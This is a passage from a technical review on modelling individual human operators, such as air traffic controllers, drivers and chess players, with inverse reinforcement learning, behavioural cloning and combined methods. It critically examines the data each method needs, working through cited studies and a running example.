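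In *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to aircraft arriving at an airport. They estimated a cost function from recorded flight paths, and a separate search program used it to plan each route in 30-second stretches. Because the two parts are separate, engineers can replace an airliner's turning and climbing limits with a drone's and plan again without retraining. This assumes controllers would want the same spacing around a drone. The recordings also didn't separate one controller's work from another's, so the cost function describes how traffic flows at the airport, not how one person directs it.

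How well replanning predicts the operator's behaviour depends on the reward function. The logarithm of the operator's choice probabilities is a reward function that fits the record perfectly, but Rawat and Rust show that it can give wrong predictions once the system behaves differently.

Adversarial methods are also common. They train two networks against each other, one to generate behaviour and the other to tell it apart from the operator's demonstrations. The best known, GAIL, produces only a policy, so it belongs with imitation learning. A related method, AIRL, also recovers a reward function, which is meant to remain valid when the system's dynamics change, but Nigam and colleagues note that AIRL can be hard to train.

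Bayesian methods estimate a probability for every possible reward function instead of picking one. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that these methods had worked only on fairly simple problems, but the uncertainty they measure is important for a personal model. In the running example, 80 decisions determine the weights so loosely that a standard 95% interval for the chance of a wide turn in geometry 3 runs from about 15% to 85%.

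### Five people at a steering wheel

In *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method*, Inga, Köpf and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology fitted a separate cost function to each of five people. The task was manual tracking, which Obermayer and Muckler had studied in the 1960s. Participants turned a steering wheel to keep a marker on a moving reference line. They practised for two minutes, then did a 90-second recorded run.

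The cost function had three features: the squared distance from the line, the squared speed of the wheel and the squared torque. The researchers used a version of maximum-entropy learning for continuous movements, and scaled each person's weights so that the torque weight was 1. They then computed the best steering for each set of weights and compared it with all five recordings. The error is the average over the wheel's angle, speed and torque.

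| Participant | Weight on distance from the line | Weight on wheel speed | Error of own model | Lowest error of another person's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 0.21 | 0.1282 | 0.1274 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 0.58 | 0.1624 | 0.1617 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 0.26 | 0.1411 | 0.1419 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 0.63 | 0.1899 | 0.1914 |
| 5 | 22.9 | 0.22 | 0.1473 | 0.1467 |

The table gives stronger evidence for two styles of steering than for five individual ones. Participants 1, 3 and 5 had similar weights, as did 2 and 4, and a model from the other group did clearly worse. On participant 1's recording, for example, the models of participants 2 and 4 had errors of about 0.18. Inga and colleagues attribute the two styles to skill. They also conclude that the method can describe individual behaviour, but only participants 3 and 4 were best described by their own models, and the differences between the last two columns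 are all tiny.

It also tested each model on the same 90 seconds it was fitted to. The results support the claim that goals are compact, because they show that three numbers can summarise a person's steering reasonably well. They can't show that goals are stable, which would take a second session, preferably with a different wheel or a different kind of reference line.

After a sudden jump in the line, participants sometimes reached the new position and sometimes stopped short, and none of the models could reproduce both with a fixed set of weights. The models also computed abrupt jumps in torque that a human arm could not produce, because they did not include the arm's dynamics.

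### Asking the operator to compare

When an operator compares two solutions, τ₁ and τ₂, instead of giving a demonstration, the usual formula for the answer is

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))),

where R is the total or average reward of a solution. This is the soft choice rule applied to two whole solutions. If their rewards are equal, either answer is equally likely, and if τ₁ is better by 2, the operator should prefer it 88% of the time.

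The most useful questions are those for which plausible weights predict different answers. In the running example, m = 0.9 and d = 0.2 fit the record fairly well and favour the wide turn in geometry 3, while m = 0.7 and d = 0.35 favour the narrow one. One question about geometry 3 therefore gives some evidence about which pair is closer to the truth, even if the controller has never met that geometry at work.

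Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, used comparisons to build a model of how air taxis land. Engineers test collision-avoidance systems on simulated encounters between aircraft, usually based on radar data. One earlier model drew on almost 400,000 encounters. Air taxis were not yet flying, so there was no radar data on them, and the researchers used expert judgement instead.

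In their method, the expert sees two sets of simulated landings and picks the more realistic. The researchers fixed two of the reward function's five parameters, a large reward for landing and a small penalty for flying backwards, so that no question would be wasted on aircraft that never land. The expert's answers determine the other three, which penalise acceleration, sudden changes in acceleration, and speed near the ground. The computer first treats all combinations of values for these three as equally likely. After each answer, it raises the probability of the combinations that predicted the answer, then picks two that are likely and far apart to generate the next question.

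The estimate came close to the target after about 40 questions, or roughly 15 minutes of an expert's time. However, the questions in these tests were answered by a computer, not an expert, using a target reward function that the researchers had chosen. The researchers made some of the answers wrong at random. An error rate of 10% hardly mattered and 20% slowed the learning, but at 30% the estimate no longer approached the target. Real experts would probably produce better results at the same error rate, because they tend to make mistakes on close comparisons, where mistakes matter less. On the other hand, the target used exactly the three features in the model, and an expert may care about something else.

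The method needs two changes before it can model one operator. The modeller would have to ask the operator which solution they would choose, because people can recognise realistic flying that is unlike their own. The modeller would also need some recorded behaviour, because the comparisons don't show how much a person's actions vary from day to day. Katz and colleagues set the randomness of the simulated landings separately, with a number called the precision.

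### When people are far from optimal

All these methods assume that operators choose at least roughly well by their own standards. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task in which people stray far from the best strategy. Each of 23 students inflated 30 simulated balloons. Each pump earned 10 points, but the balloon could burst on any pump up to the 128th, and the student then lost all the points from that balloon. The best strategy is to stop at about 64 pumps. The students averaged 29, and in 74% of trials they stopped before the balloon burst.

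The first remedy is to allow for noise in the controller's choices, which the soft choice rule already does. Larger weights mean less noise. If the controller's weights were twice as large, the controller would still trade separation against detour at the same rate, but the probability of a wide turn in geometry 1 would rise from 75% to 90%. Gleave and Toyer describe this approach as treating poor actions as random mistakes. Noise could explain some of the balloon results, since a single mistaken stop ends the trial. But it doesn't explain well why a controller turns aircraft too late every day, because random mistakes would make some turns early.

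Another remedy is to add features. Liu and colleagues used 11, including whether the previous balloon had burst at the same size. The more cautious half of the students gave more weight to earlier bursts, and the bolder half gave more to the current number of pumps. Liu and colleagues said that 30 trials were too few to fit a model to each student. However, features like these describe what the students reacted to more than what they wanted, so the reward function starts to resemble a cloned policy and loses the advantage of describing goals.

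The students may also have had the wrong idea of when balloons burst. Rawat and Rust note that economists commonly assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Where the goal is obvious, a modeller can assume the goal and estimate the beliefs instead. One study of professional tennis players assumed that servers aim to win the game, then estimated what they believed about their chances with each type of serve. A controller's goals are less clear, so the modeller usually has to assume something about the controller's beliefs.

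A bias term represents one such systematic error as a separate parameter. Suppose the controller perceives only half of the extra separation that a wide turn provides. The true weight on separation would then be about 1.65 instead of 0.82, and every recorded choice would be just as probable as before. A new display that corrected the misjudgement would raise the chance of a wide turn in geometry 1 to 94%, but the model without the bias term would still predict 75%. To tell which model is right before installing the display, the modeller would have to measure the misjudgement directly, for instance by asking the controller to estimate the separation before each turn.

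## The case for combining rewards with operator data

Behavioural cloning and reward learning both depend on data from the operator, and one person can supply only a limited amount. An agent trained on a designed reward doesn't need this data. It can practise in a simulator for longer than any human career, including on emergencies the operator has never faced, but it may learn to do the job in a way that no operator would.

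Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, ran into this problem while training an agent to steer two aircraft through an invented sector. Every six seconds the agent could turn one aircraft by 10 degrees or do nothing. Its main reward was

r = exp(−(d/6)²) − 1,

where d is an aircraft's distance from the centre of its route in nautical miles. The reward is 0 on the centre line and about −0.94 ten miles away. With this reward and some bonuses for completing the route, the agent gave an average of 113 instructions per half-hour run, often alternating between left and right turns. Controllers give as few instructions as they can, because each one takes up radio time and adds to the pilots' work.

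The researchers then penalised instructions less than a minute apart, and the average fell to 14.5. Merging consecutive small turns into one instruction brought it down to 7.2. But when the agent also had to keep the aircraft apart, the average rose to 81.2, even with the penalty and the merging. Engineers can keep adding and reweighting reward terms, but they can only correct the oddities they notice. The terms also don't describe any particular controller. That is acceptable for giving efficient advice, as with the optimised adviser in MAHALO, a European research project on automation for controllers, but not for modelling a person.

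Driving agents have similar problems. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave simulated cars 1 point for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and trained them in traffic made up of copies of themselves. The cars learned to rush, taking an average of 38 time steps per run, compared with 64 after the researchers added human data. They rushed partly because later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Most people want to arrive on time rather than as soon as possible. *SPACeR* (2025) reports that rewards of this kind also lead to unnatural acceleration and overly sharp manoeuvres.

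### Shared competence and individual style

Supporters of combining the methods argue that competent operators have most of their skill in common. Every controller keeps aircraft at least 5 miles apart, so relearning that rule from each controller's log would be wasteful. A designed reward, or a base model trained on many people's data, can supply the shared skill. The individual's data is then needed only for style, such as which aircraft the controller prefers to turn and how early.

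Combining rewards with operator data should help with the main weakness of each method. A clone is trained only on the situations in its recording, while an agent that practises in a simulator also learns to recover from its own mistakes. Reward learning has to estimate everything the operator cares about from a small record. A combined method can take the obvious goals as given.

The argument depends on distinguishing competence from style, and the distinction isn't always clear. The controller in the running example accepts three miles of detour for one mile of extra separation. An engineer could regard that as a personal habit or as a sound safety margin, and would build a different model in each case.

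### Starting from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning usually begins with random actions. *Deep Q-learning from demonstrations* begins with the operator's. A network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Hermans (2021), in *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, applied the method to air traffic conflicts, with the loss

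L = L_Q + λ₁L_n + λ₂L_E + λ₃L_reg.

L_Q is the squared error (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))². It is small when the estimate for an action agrees with the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the best next action. L_n makes the same comparison over several steps, and L_reg discourages large network weights to limit overfitting. The term that pulls the agent towards the operator is

L_E = max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E),

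where a_E is the demonstrated action and the maximum is over all available actions. The margin, l, is zero for the demonstrated action and, in Hermans's experiments, 15 for every other action. Suppose the controller chose turn A, and the network values A at 20 and B at 12. L_E is then 27 − 20 = 7, and it reaches zero only when A leads by 15.

The network first trains on the demonstrations alone. The agent then practises in the simulator, but the demonstrations stay in its memory and it keeps learning from them.

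This loss suits consistent operators better than variable ones. In geometry 1, the controller chose A 30 times and B 10 times. The average L_E over those 40 decisions is lowest when A leads by exactly 15, so an agent trained on this term alone would make the wide turn every time, like a clone that outputs only the most likely action. Hermans also warns that the method is sensitive to noisy demonstrations and that real controllers may be too inconsistent for it.

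Hermans's agent controlled one of two aircraft on crossing paths. It could turn the aircraft by 5 or 10 degrees or send it directly to its exit point. The designed reward gave −100 for a loss of separation, −5 for each heading change, and up to 1 point every ten seconds for pointing towards the exit. A conflict-resolution algorithm generated all the demonstrations. Hermans deliberately made them imperfect by limiting the algorithm to 5-degree turns.

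The first experiment used 654 demonstrated decisions, which covered five of the eleven angles at which the aircraft could meet. An agent that learned from these decisions before practising did much better over the first 750 practice runs than one that started from scratch. Its lead was small by the end of training, though it still earned more reward and flew shorter routes in the test conflicts. Hermans trained only one agent of each kind, so the final difference could be partly luck.

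A second experiment tested whether the agent would keep the demonstrator's style. These are the results for a conflict at 45 degrees:

| | Turns, in degrees | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 47.8 |
| Agent after training on demonstrations | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 44.8 |
| Agent after further practice | 10, 10, 5 | 60.5 |

All three began turning at about the same time. Making three fewer turns saves 15 points, enough to account for the practised agent's whole advantage over the demonstrator. Hermans concluded that demonstrations can raise conformance and that the agent can improve on flawed demonstrations. The table supports both conclusions but also shows a tension between them, because the practice that raised the reward removed the demonstrator's habit of turning in small steps. The evidence on conformance is also limited, because Hermans judged it by visual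 inspection at the one angle where the agent, before practising, had copied the demonstrator well. At 90 and 135 degrees, the agent avoided the conflict in its own way.

An engineer who already knows an operator's preference can also write it into the reward. Hermans gave one agent 40 points for passing in front of the other aircraft, and in a right-angle conflict it learned to pass in front even though passing behind was shorter. Hermans separately broke the reward into parts to help explain the agent's choices.

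Earlier agents for this task worked at the group level. Hermans describes how Regtuit and colleagues (2018) used a clustering algorithm to sort human solutions into strategies, and how Tran and colleagues (2019) used human demonstrations to train an agent that resolves conflicts by adding a waypoint to the route.

### Penalising departures from a clone

Another option is to clone the operator first, then train an agent on the designed reward with a penalty for acting differently from the clone. Cornelisse and colleagues use the loss

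L = L_RL + λ E[D(τ ‖ π)],

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning algorithm's usual loss, τ is the cloned policy and π is the agent's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | s) ln(τ(a | s) / π(a | s)),

which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they move apart. E averages it over the situations that the agent itself reaches. An earlier version, in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), multiplies the first part of the loss by 1 − λ and the second by λ. Raising λ from 0 to 1 then moves the agent from pure reinforcement learning to pure copying of the clone.

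In the running example, suppose an engineer's reward deducts half a point for each mile of detour and gives no credit for extra separation. In geometry 1, the wide turn then scores 1 point less than the narrow one. The clone gives the wide turn a probability of 75%. The probability that the agent learns depends on λ, and also on the direction in which the engineer measures the divergence:

| Weight of the penalty, λ | Wide turn, using D(τ ‖ π) | Wide turn, using D(π ‖ τ) |
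|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 73% | 73% |

With a small λ, D(τ ‖ π) preserves some wide turns because it becomes very large when the agent almost never does something the clone often does. The reverse measure, which *SPACeR* uses, lets the wide turns almost disappear. D(τ ‖ π) therefore seems safer for modelling a person whose less common actions matter.

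Cornelisse and colleagues fitted their clone to only 30 minutes of recorded driving. When they tested the agents among cars that replayed recorded human driving, the penalty reduced the share of runs in which the agent was at fault for a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. It also reduced the agents' average distance from the recorded driver's position, measured along the direction of travel, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. The agents drove much better than the clones, so the reward corrected some of the clones' faults.

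The results are less encouraging for modelling people. On a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the penalty raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further. A model trained by imitation scored higher, at 0.755, but crashed more often than the combined method. The 30 minutes of human data amount to about 200 nine-second scenes, which can teach an agent general driving conventions but not one person's habits.

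### Fine-tuning with a style reward

Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already do the task and adjusts it to one person. The most direct test of this approach is *Driving Like Yourself*, the benchmark in which cloning slightly outperformed inverse reinforcement learning. Its dataset, Person2Drive, contains 55 hours of driving by 50 people in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove four routes of about a kilometre, two eight times and the other two twice. The repetition made it possible to measure how much a driver's style varies on the same road.

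They described style with ten measurements, chosen because they differed most between drivers. Candidates included how often a driver changes lanes and how long it would take to hit the car in front at the current speeds. To compare two sets of drives, the researchers calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which is zero when the measurements have the same distribution in both sets. The similarity score is

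score = 1 / (1 + MMD).

A driver's own repeated drives scored 0.941 against each other, while drives by different people scored 0.681.

To personalise a model, the researchers first trained a small network, g, to calculate the ten style measurements from a trajectory and a map of the surroundings. They then adjusted the last part of a pretrained driving model to minimise

L_style = ‖g(ζ̂) − v‖²,

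where ζ̂ is the trajectory that the model proposes and v is the driver's own set of style measurements. The researchers call g a reward model. In effect, the reward is higher the closer the proposed trajectory comes to the driver's style. The rest of the driving model stays fixed, to preserve its general ability.

| Method | Similarity to the driver |
|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.6591 |
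| Direct training on the style measurements | 0.6690 |
| Preference learning | 0.6796 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.6811 |
| Combined method | 0.7055 |

The combined method scores highest, but it is only 0.024 ahead of cloning, whereas the scores for the same driver and for two different drivers differ by 0.26. In another table in the paper, the combined method averages 0.6800 over two routes, which would put it just below cloning and level with the score for two different drivers. Before personalisation, the model averaged 0.6652 on those routes. The model improved for 84% of drivers on one route and 76% on the other, so personalisation probably has a real but modest effect.

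The score also favours the combined method. The same researchers devised both, and the method trains the model to match the measurements used to calculate the score, an advantage that cloning lacks. A fairer comparison would use a measure that none of the methods had trained on, such as how often drivers can pick out the model of themselves.

The researchers also asked 50 people to compare the personalised model with the original, and 76% preferred the personalised model on one route and 72% on the other. This is useful evidence that people notice the difference and like it, but the study didn't include a cloned model, and people may like driving that is unlike their own. The benchmark results better support the claim that personalisation need not harm competence. The model's overall driving score rose from 58.2 to 70.1, while the share of routes it completed successfully fell from 98.9%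 to 98.4%.

Work on driving styles from human feedback uses reinforcement learning for the fine-tuning. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for scenes that reveal a driver's style with the help of records of people taking over from the automation, which often happens when a car is too timid or too aggressive for them. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 67,000 frames of aggressive driving, with the loss

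L = L_RL + αL_BC.

The reward in L_RL increases as the model's trajectory gets closer to the recorded aggressive one. L_BC is a cloning loss that keeps the model close to its pretrained version to preserve its driving ability. Five annotators compared the fine-tuned model with the original in 199 scenes. They judged it at least as good as the original at matching the aggressive style 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a model fine-tuned by ordinary imitation. This is some evidence for adding reinforcement learning, although the researchers had picked scenes where the original model did badly.

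Li and colleagues present the method as a step towards personalised driving, but it learned a single style from many people's recordings. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sorts drivers into aggressive, normal and cautious groups, estimates a reward function for each group by inverse reinforcement learning, and trains agents with those functions. Two cautious drivers would therefore get the same model even if one brakes later than the other.

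Two newer systems allow finer variation in driving style. *STAGE* (2026) trains one model by imitation with an adjustable style value, then uses comparisons between drives to find the value that suits the user. Written rules can replace some of the user's comparisons to save time. *Drive My Way* (2026) adjusts the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort to suit the user's instructions and the driving situation. Both approaches are easy to adjust, but one number or three weights can capture only the differences that the engineers thought to include.

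### How closely should the model resemble the operator?

Every combined method has a mixing weight, and its effect depends on which part of the loss represents the target style. For Cornelisse and colleagues, the clone represents human driving, so a larger λ makes the agent drive more like a human. For Li and colleagues, the reward represents the target style, and the cloning loss preserves the original model's behaviour. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 therefore moved the trajectories further from the aggressive recordings on average, though it also made them more varied. The weight given to cloning is informative only if the reader also knows what was cloned.

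An engineer who wants to predict the operator can choose the weight that gives the best predictions of decisions kept out of training. With little data, a sensible reward could improve the predictions. With plenty of data, the best weight will probably give the designed reward almost no influence. In the running example, the controller makes the wide turn 75% of the time in geometry 1, and adding the engineer's dislike of detours to the model can only move the forecast away from that rate.

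No such test exists for advice, because the operator's past actions are no longer the standard. Hermans acknowledged that the thesis did not establish how to balance conformance against optimal control. One option is to ask users. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed that drivers want automation to drive as they do, and that most studies judge personalisation by similarity to manual driving without asking the driver. The system it proposes changes its speed in particular places after the driver intervenes, so its driving may end up unlike the driver's manual style and still be what the driver wants. Setting the weight means deciding how closely the system should resemble the person, and a designer who sets it by maximising a similarity score assumes that closer resemblance is better.

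The designed reward has the most influence where there is little or no data from the operator. Suppose the clone gives each turn a probability of 50% in geometry 3, which the controller has never encountered. With λ = 1, the engineer's reward lowers the probability of the wide turn to 23%. Nothing in the controller's record supports that change, but the model's forecast for this controller would still include it.

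The error would also be hard to notice, because the agent's behaviour would look competent. This is especially dangerous when engineers test a new procedure on simulated controllers. An agent trained with a heavy penalty for losing separation may avoid a conflict that the real controller would have missed, and the procedure would then pass a test it should have failed.

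## How much data one operator must supply

The less data an operator supplies, the more a model depends on the engineer's assumptions. Supporters of reward learning and supporters of copying each think their own approach needs less data. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual argument for reward learning. If engineers know how the system moves, they may be able to infer the goal from only a few trajectories, and the book calls direct imitation "much less efficient". A controller's priorities might be described by two or three weights, which don't take many decisions to estimate.

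Supporters of imitation learning reply that a model of one person doesn't have to be trained from scratch. A model trained on many people already captures the skill they share, and Tang and colleagues adapted one to individual chess players with only 20 games from each. Both sides have a point, partly because they leave different requirements out of their estimates.

### Counting the costs

The operator's time is usually the scarcest input because nobody else can supply it. Reward learning typically also needs a model of the system's dynamics, many simulator steps to turn the reward into a policy, and a set of features. Simulator steps are easy to generate once a good simulator exists. Engineers have to spend time choosing the features, and they may choose the wrong ones. Adapting a shared model requires records from many other people.

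The studies of individuals covered so far, and two in chess, made these demands:

| Task | Recorded time per person | What the modellers added |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a marker along a line | 90 seconds | Three features and the wheel's dynamics |
| Comparing simulated air taxi landings | About 15 minutes (estimated) | Three features and a simulator |
| Simulated air traffic control | 60 minutes | A diagram that displays conflicts and solutions |
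| Driving in a personal style | About 66 minutes | A pretrained driving model and ten style measurements |
| Chess, 20 games | About 4 hours | A group model and long records of other players |
| Chess, 5,000 games | About 1,000 hours | A group model |

The studies measured success in different ways, so this is not a ranking. The steering models needed the least time, but they hardly distinguished one person from another.

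### How features save data

Suppose the controller in the running example meets ten geometries eight times each. A clone that counts each geometry separately bases each estimate on eight decisions, with a typical error of about 15 percentage points. A model with one weight for separation and one for detour estimates both weights from all 80 decisions, and its typical error is about 7 points.

A clone that uses a weighted sum of the same two inputs saves just as much data, because it is the same model. It also fails in the same way if the controller cares about something else, such as the pilots' workload. More data will then make the two weights more precise, but it won't correct for the missing factor.

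Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make a more general version of this argument. They studied language models trained on people's preferences. They prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward function and then deriving a policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, provided the two are equally flexible. Fitting a reward function first can lose information from the data but cannot add any. In practice this step often helps, and they think the best explanation is that a simple reward function rules out many policies. Osa and colleagues likewise advise asking whether the reward or the policy describes the behaviour more compactly.

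*Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) compared a cloning method with two reward learning methods on hundreds of small, randomly generated decision problems. For each problem, all three methods learned from the same recording of between 50 and 500 decisions by a computed optimal expert. Cloning did better as the data grew when every action in every state had its own random reward, because there was as much to learn about the reward as about the policy. Reward learning did better when only a few actions earned any reward, and better still when the reward depended on the state alone.

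The reward learners had a large advantage because the researchers used complete knowledge of the dynamics to turn each estimated reward into a policy. The experiment also scored the models by the reward they earned, not by how closely they matched the expert. The results support the claim that a simple goal can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but only if someone can supply the dynamics.

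### The arithmetic of a variable person

Suppose the controller's true rate of wide turns in geometry 1 is p = 75%. The standard error of the rate observed over n encounters is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Forty encounters give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and six give about 18. A standard error of 5 points requires 75 encounters, and 1 point requires 1,875.

With only six encounters, there is an 18% chance that every turn will be wide. A clone that relies on counting would then assign a narrow turn zero probability. There is also a 17% chance that at least three of the six turns will be narrow, which would make the controller look undecided.

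A simple precaution is to add one imaginary record of each action before counting, so that six wide turns out of six give a probability of 7/8 instead of 1. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) proves an upper limit on the error of this kind of clone, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which falls as a state appears more often in the demonstrations. With two possible actions, the limit after 40 appearances is about a fifth of the limit after six. The limit applies to each state separately, so further encounters with geometry 1 don't improve the prediction for geometry 3.

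Repetition improves the estimated probabilities, but it doesn't make the person more predictable. In the long run, no model that predicts a single action can be right more than 75% of the time in geometry 1. Only inputs that explain some of the narrow turns, such as a record of telephone calls, would raise this limit.

Estimating the ceiling also takes repetition, because short records make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who chooses between two turns by tossing a coin will, over six encounters, make the more frequent turn 66% of the time on average. The ceiling may partly explain why the Delft participants with higher consistency scores had better models.

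If a modeller has time for 40 simulated conflicts, repeating five geometries eight times each would give a rough measure of how variable the controller is. Using 40 different geometries would provide more information about which features matter, but the modeller would be unable to distinguish the controller's variability from the effect of a feature missing from the model.

### What chess players' records show

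Chess provides the largest body of evidence on modelling single people. Some players have left records far longer than any experiment could collect, although chess is not safety-critical.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues started from a Maia model of the general population and continued its training on one player's games. They ignored the first five moves by each side, which players often repeat, and compared each personal model with the Maia model for the nearest skill level. These are the shares of moves that the models predicted correctly:

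| Games by the player | Group model | Personal model | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

The rows describe different players, so the table doesn't show exactly what would happen if one person kept playing, but the pattern is steady. The personal models also stayed ahead late in the game, when almost every position was new, so they had learned something about how the player chooses beyond a list of familiar positions.

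With 1,000 games, personalisation made the predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, and their training schedule, which covered about 7.5 million positions, makes that likely. If they used the same schedule for these players, the model would have trained on each position from the 1,000 games more than 200 times. The result is therefore evidence against this way of adapting a model, but it doesn't show that every method needs at least several thousand games.

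Tang and colleagues reduced the amount of data needed from each person by changing what the model has to learn about them. They started with Maia-2, which represents each of 11 skill levels by a list of numbers called an embedding. They first gave a separate embedding to each of a set of "prototype" players, who had long records, and trained the whole model on those players' games. This taught the model to respond to differences between individuals as well as between skill levels.

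For a new player, a second network picks the most similar prototypes and averages their embeddings to get a starting embedding. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only that embedding.

The test used 110 players whom the model had not seen. With 20 games from each, accuracy rose from 51.5% for Maia-2 to 53.2%. Adapting Maia-2 without the prototype stage reached only 51.9%. The starting point scored 51.7% before any training on the new player's moves, so most of the gain came from the player's own games. Adjusting the whole model was worse than adjusting the embedding with 20 games, and slightly better with 500.

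The gain from 20 games is about as large as McIlroy-Young and colleagues found with 5,000, although the players and test positions were different. More data then added little, and accuracy was still below 54% with 500 games. Plausibly, a few games are enough to place someone among known types of player, but the habits that distinguish them from similar players take many more games to learn.

Recognising a player is easier than predicting what they will do. The matching network needed only 20 games to pick the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, but it already had long records of every candidate. An operator could likewise be easy to identify from a short session but hard to predict.

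Tang and colleagues note that the ceiling on prediction accuracy for amateur players is far below 100%, because the same player may choose different moves when a position recurs. A gain of 2 points is therefore more impressive than it looks, though nobody can say how much more without estimating the ceiling.

The figure of 20 games does not apply directly to control rooms. Twenty games contain about 800 decisions by the player, and a controller would need nearly 27 hours to face that many conflicts at the rate of the Delft experiment. The method would also need long records from many other controllers, and few organisations are likely to have an archive comparable to that of an online chess site.

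### Using an operator's time better

Evidence on drivers and robot operators is harder to compare. In some recent work, researchers focus on choosing which moments to record, and they usually judge the result by how well the machine does the task.

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared full demonstrations with corrections. To give a correction, an operator watches a robot work, takes over when it is about to fail, and then hands control back. The researchers retrained the robot on the corrections and repeated the process for four rounds. Across eight tasks, 100 runs with corrections raised the success rate by an average of 68.3 percentage points, compared with 32.7 points for 100 extra demonstrations. The time operators spent in control per run fell by 72% over the four rounds.

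This is strong evidence that a robot learns more from corrections than from repeated demonstrations of what it can already do, but weaker evidence about modelling people. In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene but a program produced the corrective movements, and none of the tasks tested whether the robot moved like a particular operator. People may also act differently when rescuing a failing robot than when doing their normal work.

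The operator also has to keep watching between corrections. To reduce this burden, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use some initial supervised runs to train the learner to recognise situations in which its action would differ from the operator's. It then requests a demonstration in those situations. In simulated driving and grid-world tasks, they report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over a method that requests demonstrations when the learner's uncertainty is high.

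Asking about disagreements could waste the time of an operator whose actions vary in the same situation, although the method seems well suited to a personal model. Even a perfect clone that samples its actions would disagree with the controller in 37.5% of encounters with geometry 1. The learner could therefore keep asking about a situation it already models as well as possible.

### Guarantees from theory

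Theorists study how many demonstrations guarantee a good result in the worst case. They usually judge the result by how much less reward the model gets than the person it imitates, so a model can score well while acting quite unlike that person.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analysed clones that learn each state separately. With N demonstrations of H decisions each, and |S| possible states, the expected loss for a consistent expert is at most about

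|S|H²/N.

H is squared because one mistake can reduce the reward from every later decision. Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of a mistake at each decision and earns nothing from the first mistake onwards. On average, it loses about half a decision's reward over ten decisions, but about two decisions' reward over twenty. Without knowledge of the dynamics, no method can improve on this formula in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

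When the dynamics are known, the number of demonstrations needed grows with H^1.5 instead of H², where H is the number of decisions in a run. For runs of 100 decisions, that is roughly a tenth as many demonstrations, ignoring constants. The method copies the expert in recorded states, and elsewhere chooses actions that make it visit states about as often as the expert did. The saving comes from knowing the dynamics, since the method doesn't estimate a reward function. The proof covers only experts who always act the same way in the same state.

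Assuming that the expert is optimal can reduce the data needed even further. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, show that under this assumption, in problems with three states, known dynamics and a reward only at the end, the loss need not grow with the number of decisions. Without assuming optimality, some growth is unavoidable. The controller in the running example is unlikely to fit the assumption, because their choices vary within a single geometry.

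Cloning looks more promising when the model uses the same parameters at every time step, as most neural networks do. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the loss then grows in proportion to H if the expert is consistent. If the expert is variable, the worst case is still H², unless the clone can recover from mistakes. The proofs assume that the clone can represent the expert's policy exactly.

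In their formula, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies the clone could represent. A table that stores one of two actions for each of 100 situations can represent 2¹⁰⁰ policies, a number whose natural logarithm is 69. A model with two feature weights, each limited to 100 values, can represent at most 10,000 policies, with a logarithm of 9.2. Using features therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed to about 13% of what the table needs.

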